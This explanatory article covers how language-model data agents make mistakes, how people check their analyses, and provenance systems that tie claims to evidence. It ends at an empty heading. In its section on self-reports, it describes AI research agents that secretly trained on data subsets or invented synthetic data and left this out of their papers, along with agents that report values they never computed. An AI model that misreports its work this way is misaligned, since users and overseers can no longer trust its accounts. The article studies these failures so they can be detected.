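# Making data analyses by language models inspectable: code, data and the evidence behind each claim

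## How a language model analyses data, and where mistakes enter

To analyse data with a language model, a person gives a dataset to a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, asks a question about it in ordinary language, and gets back a written answer. A language model is a program that continues a text, and many datasets are too large to fit into the text it can take in at once. The model therefore writes a short program, usually in Python or SQL (the standard language for querying databases). The system runs that program on the data, and the model turns the output into prose. Companies already use this for everyday work. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that OpenAI's finance, engineering and research staff use to ask questions about some 70,000 datasets.

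An analyst who filters a spreadsheet by hand sees the rows disappear and may notice if too many do. Someone who receives only a model's written conclusion can't see such steps and can only judge whether the conclusion sounds right. An interface can make some of the steps visible by showing the code, the intermediate results, the data, and the choices the model made on its own. Which of these are worth showing depends on what kinds of mistakes occur.

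### The loop

When a person types a question, the system sends it to the model with the dataset's column names, the type of value in each column and often a few sample rows. The model writes code, and the system runs it and returns the output, which may be a number, a table or an error message. The model then either writes more code or writes the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an agent: a language model inside a "harness" of instructions and callable functions, or tools, with a control loop that runs until the model produces a final answer. The paper uses "chatbot" to mean an agent with a user interface.

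The loop lets the agent fix some of its own mistakes. When a wrong filter makes a query in OpenAI's tool return zero rows, the agent looks for the cause, adjusts the query and tries again. Crashes and empty tables are therefore often fixed before the user sees them, and the mistakes that reach the user tend to be in code that runs without errors and gives a believable number. Xu and colleagues list several mistakes that can "silently invalidate results", including mishandled missing values.

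Law and colleagues use an example in which a product manager asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, where foreign mobile shoppers run into trouble in an online shop. The chatbot answers that in South Africa 31.30% of users give up between filling the cart and starting to pay. "31.30%" is a *data claim*, a span of the model's text that states something about the data, as is a vaguer phrase such as "a substantial proportion". The *evidence* is the computed result behind the claim, with the steps and data that produced it. Here 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in the cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 points. The figure is therefore a share of all South African mobile visitors, which the chatbot's sentence doesn't make clear. As a share of those who had filled a cart, it would be about 47%.

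*Provenance* is the record of a result's source data and the operations applied to it, in order. For the shop figure, the operations are selecting the mobile visits, selecting the South African ones among them, counting how many reached each page on the way to a purchase, and subtracting the counts. A *trace* is the running record of an agent's steps that the system shows to the user, including dead ends and retries. An *assumption* is a choice the model made that the user did not specify. For example, if a user asks OpenAI's tool about business growth without giving dates, and ignores its request for them, the tool may use the last seven days or the last 30.

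### Five items or two products

Suppose a seller uploads a table of orders and asks, "How many items purchased in November were returned?" Each row is one order for one product, and "sku" is the product's identifier. The example is slightly adapted from *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024).

| order_date | sku | quantity | order_status |
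|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | C-310 | 1 | Returned to Seller |
| 4 November | A-114 | 3 | Returned to Seller |
| 12 November | B-207 | 4 | Delivered to Buyer |
| 19 November | D-552 | 2 | Returned to Seller |
| 27 November | A-114 | 1 | Delivered to Buyer |

The model writes three lines of Python:

```python
nov = orders[orders.order_date.dt.month == 11]
back = nov[nov.order_status == "Returned to Seller"]
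back.quantity.sum()
```

The code runs without error and prints 5, and the model answers that customers returned five items. But the seller wanted to know how many different products might have a quality problem, and that number is 2. Replacing the last line with `back.sku.nunique()`, which counts distinct identifiers, would have given it. (Counting rows also gives 2 here, by luck. If customers had sent back the same product in two separate orders, the row count and the product count would part.)

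### Where the mistakes get in

Misreading the question is only one way to go wrong with this table.

| Mistake | In the November example | Where a sign of it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Adds up units (5) when the seller wanted distinct products (2) | In neither code nor data, unless the checker knows what the seller wanted |
| Misread column or value | Looks for the status "Returned", which no row contains, and reports 0 | In the data |
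| Wrong calculation | For the share of November orders that came back, divides 2 by all five orders (40%), not by November's four (50%) | In the code |
| Omitted filter | Forgets the month and counts October's return too: 3 products | In the code, as a missing line; in the data, as an October row |
| Correct result, misreported | Computes 2, then writes "two customers returned items" | In neither; only in the gap between output and sentence |

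A misread question is hard to catch because the rest of the work is in order. A programmer who reviewed those three lines of code without knowing the seller's purpose would see `sum` and approve them. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. In that study, three models built small interactive tools for questions such as what happens to profit if marketing spend rises by 15%. When a question had an objective, up to 77.5% of the working tools misrepresented it, and when it had constraints, up to 58.2% misrepresented those. The tools looked plausible and responded to clicks, and only reading the code line by line revealed the fault.

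When a model misreads a column or value, the code can look correct because the mistake is about what the table contains. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives an example from a standard test set: a request to name the schools "in Riverside" returns six schools if the model filters on the district column, seven on the city column and sixty on the county column. Errors in loading the file are a similar problem. *OGDA* (2026), an error analysis of one data agent, lists mishandled headers, skipped rows, wrong unit conversions and misread dates. An empty result, as in the table above, is easier to catch, since someone may question a zero. If half the returns had the status "Returned" and the other half "Returned to Seller", filtering on either one would give a number that is too low but looks plausible.

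Most people checking a computer's work would expect to find wrong calculations. Someone who reads the code has a fair chance of spotting them, for example by noticing a wrong denominator. Sometimes the error is also visible in the data, as when a faulty join (the operation that matches rows of two tables) turns two five-row rankings into a table of 25 rows.

An omitted filter is harder to spot in code than a wrong one, because the checker has to notice that a line is missing. The model's explanation can also hide the omission from a user who checks only the explanation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which trial accounts are excluded from the figures according to the written explanation, but included by the query that ran.

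Misreporting happens after the computation has finished. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) has categories for agents that ignore their own correct output when they pick the final answer and for agents that describe values and patterns they never computed. *DSAEval* (2026) found final reports that the executed code does not support. A subtler error is to draw the wrong conclusion from a correct number. In *NIBench* (2026), a test on brain-imaging studies, one agent computed a range of plausible values for an effect. The range included zero, so the effect might not exist, but the agent concluded in favour of it because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant. Those analyses all used the same participants, so their agreement added little evidence.

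### How often it happens

The strongest models of autumn 2026 still get a substantial share of hard analysis tasks wrong. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers). The tasks require an agent to find and combine evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed in 28–38% of their runs. On KramaBench, which has 104 questions over collections of messy files, the three scored 79–82%. Human experts scored about 77% on KramaBench, according to figures reproduced in *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The best agents therefore match or outperform people on this kind of task, but the roughly one-fifth of answers they get wrong are no easier to spot.

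Models' scores vary greatly between tests. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food-delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows of data and set 210 tasks, such as finding fraudulent accounts or forecasting courier pay. The best of 14 models, Opus 5.5, solved 34.8%. Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, a company that sells data-analysis software, and may have had some interest in a hard test, but they release the tasks and one version of the data. On the older Spider 2.0-Snow benchmark, where models only have to write a correct SQL query, the top score has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. However, Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of that benchmark's released reference queries, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers. These percentages don't show how often models get ordinary questions about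 ordinary spreadsheets wrong, because benchmark designers pick tasks that are hard enough to separate models.

A failed analysis can look normal, which matters to anyone designing a display. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs of the agent DS-STAR that scored zero, all using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 405 of them (70%), the agent gave a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. A stronger model would fail less often, but there is no obvious reason why its failures would be easier to notice.

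Arithmetic causes few of the mistakes. Sourati and colleagues used three language models as raters to assign causes to 790 wrong values that agents gave after looking at the data. Using the wrong slice of data accounted for 40.5%, misusing documents and web pages for 26.4%, trouble in producing the answer for 16.4%, and computation for 9.1%. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain, but computation's share stayed between 8% and 12% for both weak and strong models. Among the three strongest models, the agent's own output already contained the right value in 32% of the wrong cases. For example, when asked for a region's research intensity, Opus 5.5 reported a stored average, although it had also calculated the correct figure from the totals.

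Some agents skip the loop, which leaves no evidence to show for their claims about the data. GPT-5.5, an older model, answered 54% of the tasks without running anything, despite an instruction to compute from the data. Across all seven models, such answers were right in 7% of runs, compared with 44% when the agent had looked at the data.

A model's stated confidence also doesn't reliably identify its wrong answers. *EarthRecord (2026)*, a test on satellite imagery, measured how well confidence separates right conclusions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.84, while several smaller models scored 0.63 to 0.67.

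### Why a better model does not settle an ambiguous question

Stronger models make fewer wrong calculations and misread fewer columns, so those mistakes may be temporary. The November question is different because the right answer depends on what the seller wants to know. One seller may ask it to find out how many units to restock, and another may ask it of the same table to find out how many products have a defect. No single number can be right for both, and even a model that reads the table perfectly cannot learn from it which one the seller means. Gu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that because misinterpretation comes with the flexibility of natural language, such errors are "likely to persist no matter what the underlying LLM is".

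*Beyond Correctness* (2026) calls a question underspecified when the conversation so far allows several plausible readings that lead to different queries. If the agent answers without resolving the doubt, the paper calls a wrong answer a "silent failure" and one that happens to be right an "ungrounded success". An answer of 5 to the seller who is restocking would be an ungrounded success.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, deliberately made 51 prediction tasks ambiguous. They renamed the column to predict, added a second column that looked equally suitable, and asked the agent to predict "value". Five agents chose the wrong column in 39–63% of runs and hardly ever mentioned the doubt in their final answer. The two strongest models in the test had the lowest and highest error rates: Gemini 3.1 Pro at 39% and GPT-5.4 at 63%. When the agents could put one question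 to a truthful helper, these rates fell to 4% for Gemini and 24% for GPT-5.4. The agents could therefore use the missing information once they had it, but they were bad at judging when to ask. Prompts that encouraged questions also produced needless ones on clear tasks, and prompts that discouraged questions led the agents to guess silently again. The percentages are a poor guide to daily use because the models date from the spring and the ambiguity is artificial.

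Xu, Lin and Ma tested newer models on ambiguity closer to the November kind. They wrote 204 sets of three requests over real databases. The requests in a set are identical except that one asks for reading A, one asks for reading B, and one leaves the choice open. The prompt told the models to state any assumption and to supply queries for other readings. The four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) answered the specific requests correctly in 80–98% of sets. Given the open request, they returned both readings in only 15–58% of the sets where they could compute both. When a model left out a reading, it could compute it on request in 72–94% of cases. The larger model in each family reported both readings two or three times as often as the smaller one. Capability therefore does help models report the choice, though it doesn't improve their guesses about what the user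 intended.

Two reasonable readings of a question can give very different answers. One question in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting rows gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. BIRD's answer key has 2,260, so a model that answers 55 is marked wrong. On 79 BIRD questions with two defensible readings, accepting either one raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. For questions like these, a higher score mostly means closer agreement with the habits of whoever wrote the key.

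The same model may interpret a question differently from one run to the next. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6.1 Sol took "winter" to mean December to February in one run and a longer season in two others, and only the longer season gave the right answer. Of the wrong runs by the six leading models, 35% were on questions that the same model got right in another run. Not all of this inconsistency comes from ambiguous questions, but it means that a correct answer in one run is weak evidence that the next run will be correct.

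Context can remove some of the doubt. OpenAI's tool looks up the company's own definitions of its metrics and stores corrections from users, so a question about "active users" may need no clarification there. Where nobody has written a definition down, the agent can ask the user, or it can answer every reading and point out the choice between them. Xu, Lin and Ma tested answering every reading, using one call to decide whether a request is open to several readings and a separate call to answer each one. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests for which every reading was covered by 29 to 63 percentage points, without a stronger model. The seller would then see both figures, two products and five units, and could pick one.

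## What people look at when they check an analysis

Giving the seller both figures helps only when the system has recognised that the question is ambiguous. If the model has misread a column or left out a filter, someone has to find the error from what the interface shows. Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals try to find such errors and recorded what each looked at and in what order.

### How the study worked

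The participants worked at a large software company. Ten were program managers, half did their analyses mainly in spreadsheets, and one had never written code.

To get realistic mistakes, Gu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets. They then gave 50 of the questions it got wrong to Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis tool of 2023, which failed on 22. The assistant had made a real error in eight of the ten final tasks and answered the other two correctly. Current models would probably get several of these tasks right, but they still make the same kinds of mistake.

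The left half of the screen was a *procedure view*, which shows what the model did. It had a plain-language explanation, with the code and its comments behind a button. The right half was a *data view*, which shows what the model worked on and produced. It held the original table, the result and the *intermediate tables*, which show the data between steps. Participants could sort and filter any table, or switch to a summary with a small chart and basic statistics for each column. Buttons in the explanation opened the matching table, and clicking on a table scrolled the explanation to the matching step.

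Participants imagined that an intern had asked an AI assistant a question and didn't know whether the answer was right. They also got a fuller description of the analysis's purpose, so they could notice if the assistant had misread the question. A practice task with a deliberate error made them watch for mistakes. They then worked through one to four tasks at their own pace, thinking aloud, and could not ask the assistant follow-up questions. This produced 52 checking episodes, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

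### From the procedure to the data

In 41 of the 52 episodes, people began with the procedure. The layout may have encouraged this, since the explanation was in view and the tables were in collapsible panels at the side. Some people wanted an outline of what the model had done, while others checked details as small as the spelling of column names. Most also looked at the tables as they read, and some repeated the model's filter by hand to see whether they got the same rows.

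People noticed a possible problem and investigated it 31 times. In 17 of these cases they next examined the data to see whether the numbers made sense, and in the other 14 they investigated through the procedure. In 13 of the 17 cases where they examined the data, they had been following the procedure until then.

One task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products in an online grocer's catalogue. The assistant's list left out everything sold under a second brand name, "Nivea Men". A data scientist checking the answer started with the procedure, then saw that more than five products in the original table had a rating of 5, yet the result table included lower ratings. To find out why, the data scientist went through the intermediate tables and the code behind them, noticed the "Nivea Men" brand in the data, and concluded that the answer was wrong. Reading the code alone probably would not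 have revealed the error, because a filter for "Nivea" looks right to anyone who doesn't know that the second brand exists.

Another task asked which city had the most incoming flights, and then how many flights each airline had to that city with one week left until departure. A data analyst at first read only the plain-language explanation and saw that the assistant had applied its filters in the wrong order. The order matters because the busiest city overall may not be the busiest among flights a week away. The analyst then looked at the tables too and found a second problem in the code. The assistant had counted rows, but each row was a booking, so one flight could be counted many times. The analyst confirmed this error by checking the result table. A software engineer also noticed the wrong filter order from the explanation. That mistake would have been hard to see in the result, because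 a list of airlines with flight counts looks much the same either way.

The explanation also helped when it included an assumption. In a task about hotel rankings, a column called "2021" held only a flag, but the assistant treated it as each hotel's rank in that year. Two participants caught the mistake by reading this assumption in the explanation. Gu and colleagues noticed that people often found errors faster when the assistant's output included its assumptions, but they didn't vary this deliberately, and the tasks differed in other ways too.

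### Checks that failed

In one task, the November question about returned items, a program manager who normally worked in spreadsheets went through the original orders by hand, then used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result table matched, so the manager accepted the answer. But the assistant had counted units instead of distinct products, and the manager made the same error by relying on the assistant's method.

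O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, distinguish two kinds of checks. Some stay inside the exchange between the person and the AI, such as running its code or asking it to explain itself. Others bring in a separate point of comparison, such as a hand calculation, a known result or a colleague. The program manager's check looked like a hand calculation, but it wasn't independent of the model.

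On the flights task, another software engineer at first doubted the result table because it seemed to contain too little information. After comparing the explanation and the code with the data, the engineer decided that the result "looked more or less correct", although it contained both of the errors that the data analyst had found.

Gu and colleagues give no overall rate of errors caught, but they list what happened in each episode. In 11 of the 39 episodes with a faulty analysis, the list shows no moment when the person noticed a problem. Some of these people may have seen the error just as they gave their verdict, so the errors in these 11 episodes were not necessarily all missed. In 6 of the 13 episodes with a correct analysis, the person suspected a problem. One of them, a program manager with a finance background, had estimated how many rows a merged table should contain and thought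 the actual number didn't match the estimate.

Simple sanity checks can also mislead. A finance manager wanted to see whether a table's percentages added up to 100. The assistant had calculated them in the wrong direction, so they added up to 100 along one side of the table but not the other. Whether the check exposed the error would depend on which side the manager added up.

### What people bring with them

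Participants who didn't know Python could often follow the analysis if they knew another way of handling data. A strategist with no Python experience worked out which SQL steps would answer the question, then compared them with the explanation and the comments in the code. A software engineer said the tasks were like a code review. The program manager who misjudged the November question was used to tables with hundreds of thousands of rows and, in both assigned tasks, worked mainly from the data.

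People who couldn't follow the code sometimes doubted the tables as well. One participant relied on the original table more than the intermediate ones because it wasn't clear whether the model had divided the data properly. Another called the column summaries "kind of useless to me", since nothing on the screen explained where they came from. Yet the summaries were among the more dependable parts of the display, because ordinary software calculated them and would produce the same summary from the same table every time.

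People who can read code may still miss its mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote the queries themselves. The other half had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write the queries and concentrated on checking its SQL. The second group took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and a newer model would probably narrow it. In both groups, participants' positive remarks during a task were a poor guide to whether their final answer was right.

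*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) surveyed ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. They saw only plain-language explanations of eight analyses, each with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. The three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and some serious flaws went unnoticed by everyone. Participants were better at spotting wrong statements than omissions. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored the season, though marketing people know that seasons matter. Several wanted to see actual data. A chief marketing officer objected that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results".

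Showing more data can make people more confident in wrong results. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites older research on spreadsheet users, who were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident, even with no sign of whether the values were correct.

### What people do at work

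Gu and colleagues asked their participants to check analyses and gave them an interface built for checking. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied what people do without such a request or interface. In September and October 2025, they interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners from eight countries, recruited through a professional society. "Vibe analysis" is their name for exploring data and making charts by describing what one wants to a language model, looking at the result and asking again.

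Most of these practitioners said they didn't fully trust the models, but their checks were mostly light. Eight looked for visible errors, which one called "the sniff test". Five checked a few individual values, and five compared simple statistics such as the minimum and maximum with the source data. Three checked against the raw data, and only two read through the code. These are self-reports from a small group, so they are weak evidence of how common each habit is.

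The contrast with the 41 episodes that began with the procedure is probably because chat tools that return a finished chart often don't show the code behind it, and some of the practitioners work in Excel or Tableau and couldn't have read the code anyway. One practitioner described code that runs and produces output that looks fine at first glance, but groups the data incorrectly or uses an unsuitable default setting.

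Practitioners also found checking laborious. One said the only way to trust a final result was to go through the code line by line. Another said a model might start inventing data at any moment, so it needed close attention throughout. Four complained about the time and effort needed to turn the output into a finished product. Spivak and colleagues recommend that tools build in some of these checks and show more clearly what the model did to the data.

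O'Brien and colleagues found similar habits among researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. They analysed 506 written accounts from the summer of 2025, each describing one occasion when a researcher used an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher ran the code, in 22.5% they inspected its output, and in 19.4% they read the code. Only 2% mentioned review by another person. Since agents now fix most crashes themselves, users learn very little from running the code, the most common check.

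The researchers' confidence in their own checking had no detectable link to which checks they reported or how many. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. Their accounts were short and may leave out some checks, but nothing in them supports treating confidence as a sign of careful checking.

Spreadsheet users have a similar difficulty when an agent changes many cells at once. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an early version of an agent that paused after each step, described the step and highlighted the cells it had changed. Four said that the values hid the logic behind them. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical across a large range. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what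 to question.

### What an interface needs to provide

Gu and colleagues observed how people behaved with a single interface. They did not compare it with another, so their study cannot show that any feature makes people catch more errors. Together with the other studies, it does support a list of things that people need in order to check an analysis:

1. Procedure and data side by side, with each step linked to its table. Participants often moved between the two, and the data scientist on the Nivea task needed both to explain the odd ratings.
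2. Original and intermediate tables that people can sort and filter. The result table could not reveal the missing Nivea brand, because the products were no longer in it.
3. An account of each operation that doesn't require Python. Participants who could translate the steps into SQL managed well, while others lost confidence when they couldn't follow the code.
4. The formula or rule behind a group of values, shown once. Sabouri and colleagues' participants could not realistically inspect every cell.
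5. A statement of how the model understood the question and the columns. This is how two people caught the misread hotel column. The program manager on the November task might have benefited from a plain statement that "items" meant units.
6. Labels that separate what the model wrote from what ordinary software calculated. Without them, one participant dismissed reliable column summaries.
7. Suggestions about what to check, including comparisons that don't depend on the model's own account. One researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' survey made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the generated code on them. A tool could offer to do the same, and the user would then have to judge only a few rows.

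## Recording the run and tying each claim to its evidence

An interface can show an intermediate table only if the system has stored it or can rebuild it. To show the evidence behind the words "five items", the interface also needs a link from those words to a computed result. Recording the run is mostly ordinary software engineering, but linking is harder because the model writes the sentence and usually also chooses what to link it to.

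### What to record

For the November question, a full record would contain six things.

| Item | For the November question | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The seller's exact words and the reading the system chose | That "items" could mean units or products |
| Data version | The file's name, the upload time and a fingerprint calculated from its contents | That the table has changed since, for example because another order came back |
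| Code as executed | The three lines in the order they ran, with any failed attempts | That the agent rewrote the code afterwards |
| Outputs | The printed 5, with warnings and error messages | That the sentence differs from the output |
| Intermediate tables | `nov` with four rows, `back` with two | That a filter removed too many rows or too few |
| Software environment | The versions and settings of Python and its libraries | That another setting would read 04/11 as 11 April |

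*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, found that 83% of these systems release code but only 38% release execution traces and seeds (the starting numbers that make random steps repeatable). Readers need a record of the run to tell whether an agent actually produced a figure, because an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files behind.

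A written description without the code can leave out choices that affect the analysis. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a published social science study. The original researchers had not explained, in their paper or its supplement, how they treated the income value 999,996, which stood for "no answer", or how they grouped the survey's education codes. Their archived script shows both. Without it, the agents made different but defensible choices from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

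Large intermediate tables take up a lot of storage. A system can instead store each table's row count, column names and fingerprint, and rebuild the table when someone asks for it. Rebuilding only works if the record also includes the data version, the environment and any random seeds.

### Where, why and how

Database researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance. If r₁ to r₅ are the five orders in the November table, from top to bottom, the two returned orders are r₂ (three units of A-114) and r₄ (two units of D-552).

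- *Where-provenance* is the place a value came from. The 3 and the 2 in the filtered table come from the quantity cells of r₂ and r₄. The total, 5, is not a copy of any cell, so strictly only its ingredients have where-provenance.
- *Why-provenance* is the set of input rows that together are enough to produce the result. For the total, that set is {r₂, r₄}.
- *How-provenance* is the way those rows combine. Here it is 3·r₂ + 2·r₄, where each r is 1 if the row is present and 0 if it is not. Setting r₄ to 0 gives 3, which would be the total without the order of 19 November. If the model had forgotten to filter by month, the expression would be 1·r₁ + 3·r₂ + 2·r₄, or 6.

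The seller's two possible answers, five units and two products, have the same why-provenance because both rest on r₂ and r₄. An interface that highlights only the rows behind a number would therefore highlight the same rows for both, and the seller couldn't tell which question the model had answered. The answers differ in the column used (quantity or product identifier) and the operation applied to it (adding up or counting distinct values).

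None of the three kinds lists rows that a filter wrongly removed. One of Gu and colleagues' participants found the missing "Nivea Men" products by going through the original table, but they would not appear in any account of what produced the top five. To make such omissions visible, the record must also include each filter's condition and the row counts before and after filtering.

### Why the model's own account is not enough

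A model's own account of what it did can leave things out, although asking for one is simpler than recording the run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows this by testing two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task, run experiments and write a paper about them. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score meant that something had gone wrong.

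In one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory scored 71%, above the expected maximum of 70%. The generated code showed that it had used only a subset of the data. In another run it made up a synthetic dataset, according to the logs, to speed up training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used subsets or created its own data in five of 20 runs, four of which reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes omitted this too. Someone who read only the papers with these omissions would have seen excellent results that appeared to come from the dataset the researchers had supplied.

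Luo and colleagues then measured how much the record helps an auditor. For each of four faults, such as training on the test data, they gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had the fault. From the paper alone, the model judged 51% of the projects correctly, about as many as by guessing. With the logs and code, it judged 74% correctly but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues planted the rarer faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so natural cases may be harder to find.

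These systems ran on models from 2025, but the problem has continued. In one scenario in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents often generated substitute data, and in 13 of 63 runs they did so without disclosing it. When the researchers removed the pressure to finish from the instructions, the agents generated such data about as often but failed to disclose it in only two of 63 runs. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a method for auditing agent-written papers against their code, has a category for papers that name a dataset while the code generates synthetic data or uses a small part of the real one.

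*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's record by origin. The software that runs the agent can record a link as events happen, a person or another model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it, for example by adding a citation to its own text. The survey rates declared links, including the model's written reasoning, as the weakest, because a model may cite a passage that it did not use. It also found no description of a system that protects its traces against later editing, which matters if the person who checks an analysis and the person who holds the log have different interests.

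Even an accurate log doesn't show whether a claim is sound. As Wang and colleagues point out, a result can influence what an agent writes without supporting it. W3C PROV, the web standard for describing provenance, has relations for using an item, generating it and deriving it from another, but none for supporting a claim. Software can log the first three, but deciding whether a result supports a claim requires judging what the claim means.

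Agents often fail to tie their claims to the right evidence. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results from those files that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a related fault, the "report-code traceability gap", in which nobody can trace a claim back to executed code or logs. Researchers have tried four ways of linking claims to the record of the run.

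### Citing cells in a table of results

Law and colleagues make the agent do its analysis in a *reference table*, whose cells store both the steps and the results. The agent doesn't write free-form code. It calls tools that add, change or remove parts of the table. A row defines a group of shop visits, a column runs a computation on each group, and a filter narrows the groups. For the question about foreign mobile shoppers, the work goes like this:

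1. The agent adds a row for visits on mobile devices.
2. It adds a filter that keeps only visits from South Africa.
3. It adds a column that calculates what share of these visits reached each stage: viewing a page, filling a cart, starting to pay and buying. The table now has one cell, which contains all three steps and their results. Every result in it has an identifier.
4. The agent writes its answer and wraps each data claim in a tag that names the identifiers it rests on. For "67.3% added items to their cart", the tag names `cell-0-0-6`. For "31.30% of users abandon their sessions", it contains a subtraction, `cell-0-0-6 - cell-0-0-7`.
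5. When the user hovers over "31.30%", a panel lists the two filters, shows the stages with cart and checkout highlighted, and prints 67.3% − 36.0% = 31.3%.

The panel also makes the denominator clear. It shows one share of all South African mobile visits subtracted from another, so a user who expected a share of the people with a filled cart can see that the denominator is different without reading any Python. Calculating the expected share would require division, which the citation format also allows, along with addition, multiplication and comparisons.

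Because ready-made functions perform every step, the interface can describe each one in a fixed form such as "filter by country", and the description always matches what ran. However, this limits the available analyses. Law and colleagues worked with a clickstream analyst for two months to choose four ways of defining a group and five computations, and a programmer has to add a function for anything else. Unlike the cells, the tags are declared by the agent, which is instructed to wrap every claim and picks the identifiers.

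### Binding claims to variables

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, let the agent write ordinary Python and build the links into the code. Their system keeps a graph, a network of arrows that runs from the raw data through the program's variables to the sentences in the answer. After each piece of code runs, the software notes which variables are new and reads the code to see which older variables they depend on. The agent adds the sentences with two commands. In the November example, it might write:

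```python
units = back.quantity.sum()
products = back.sku.nunique()
a = bind(units, "Customers returned 5 units ordered in November")
b = bind(products, "The returned units belong to 2 products")
c = infer([a, b], "5 units do not fit into 2 products one each",
          "Customers returned several units of at least one product")
submit_answer([a, c])
```

`bind` attaches a sentence to a variable, and the system rejects the command if the variable doesn't exist. `infer` derives a new sentence from earlier ones and requires a stated reason. On `submit_answer`, the system follows the graph's arrows back from the final sentences and keeps only what they depend on. A sentence counts as traceable if every path back ends in the raw data. The arrows connect whole variables, so the graph records that `units` comes from `back` and `back` from `nov`, but not which rows each variable depends on.

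An agent doesn't do this reliably just because someone asks it to. Jin and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 36,000 examples from a stronger one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a numerical reward. The reward has three parts:

*reward = share of code steps that ran + average score of the inferences + score of the answer*

The reward adds the fraction of code steps that run, the average score of the inferences, and a judge's score for the final answer and its evidence, as a fraction of the maximum. A separate model checks each inference and gives it 1 if the conclusion follows and −0.5 if it doesn't. If nine of ten code steps run, three of four inferences pass, and the judge gives eight points out of ten, the reward is 0.9 + (3 − 0.5)/4 + 0.8 = 2.325. A correct answer that rests on a bad inference therefore gets a lower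 reward than one with sound support.

On four sets of data analysis tasks, VeriGraph's trained model scored 73.7 overall, about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.2. The grounding rate, as Jin and colleagues call it, is more relevant here. To measure it, a language model splits each answer into single claims and checks how many are supported by the evidence that the system exposes. VeriGraph reached 87.6%, compared with 73.6% for Opus 4.5 and 78.5% for GPT-5.4, the best of the other systems. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both worked in an ordinary loop of code and output, and newer versions of both have since been released. The same small model that VeriGraph uses, without the training and in an ordinary loop, reached 59.5%.

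Two variants of the training are more informative than the headline comparison. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the overall score fell from 70.4 (with no reinforcement learning) to 65.4, and the grounding rate fell from 85.3% to 76.5%. When they left out the examples of complete analyses, the grounding rate rose to 95%, but the overall score fell to 37.8, because the model had learned to attach sentences to variables without learning to solve the task. A high grounding rate can therefore accompany poor answers, and an interface that presented it as a sign of quality would mislead people.

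### Phrases that the data computes

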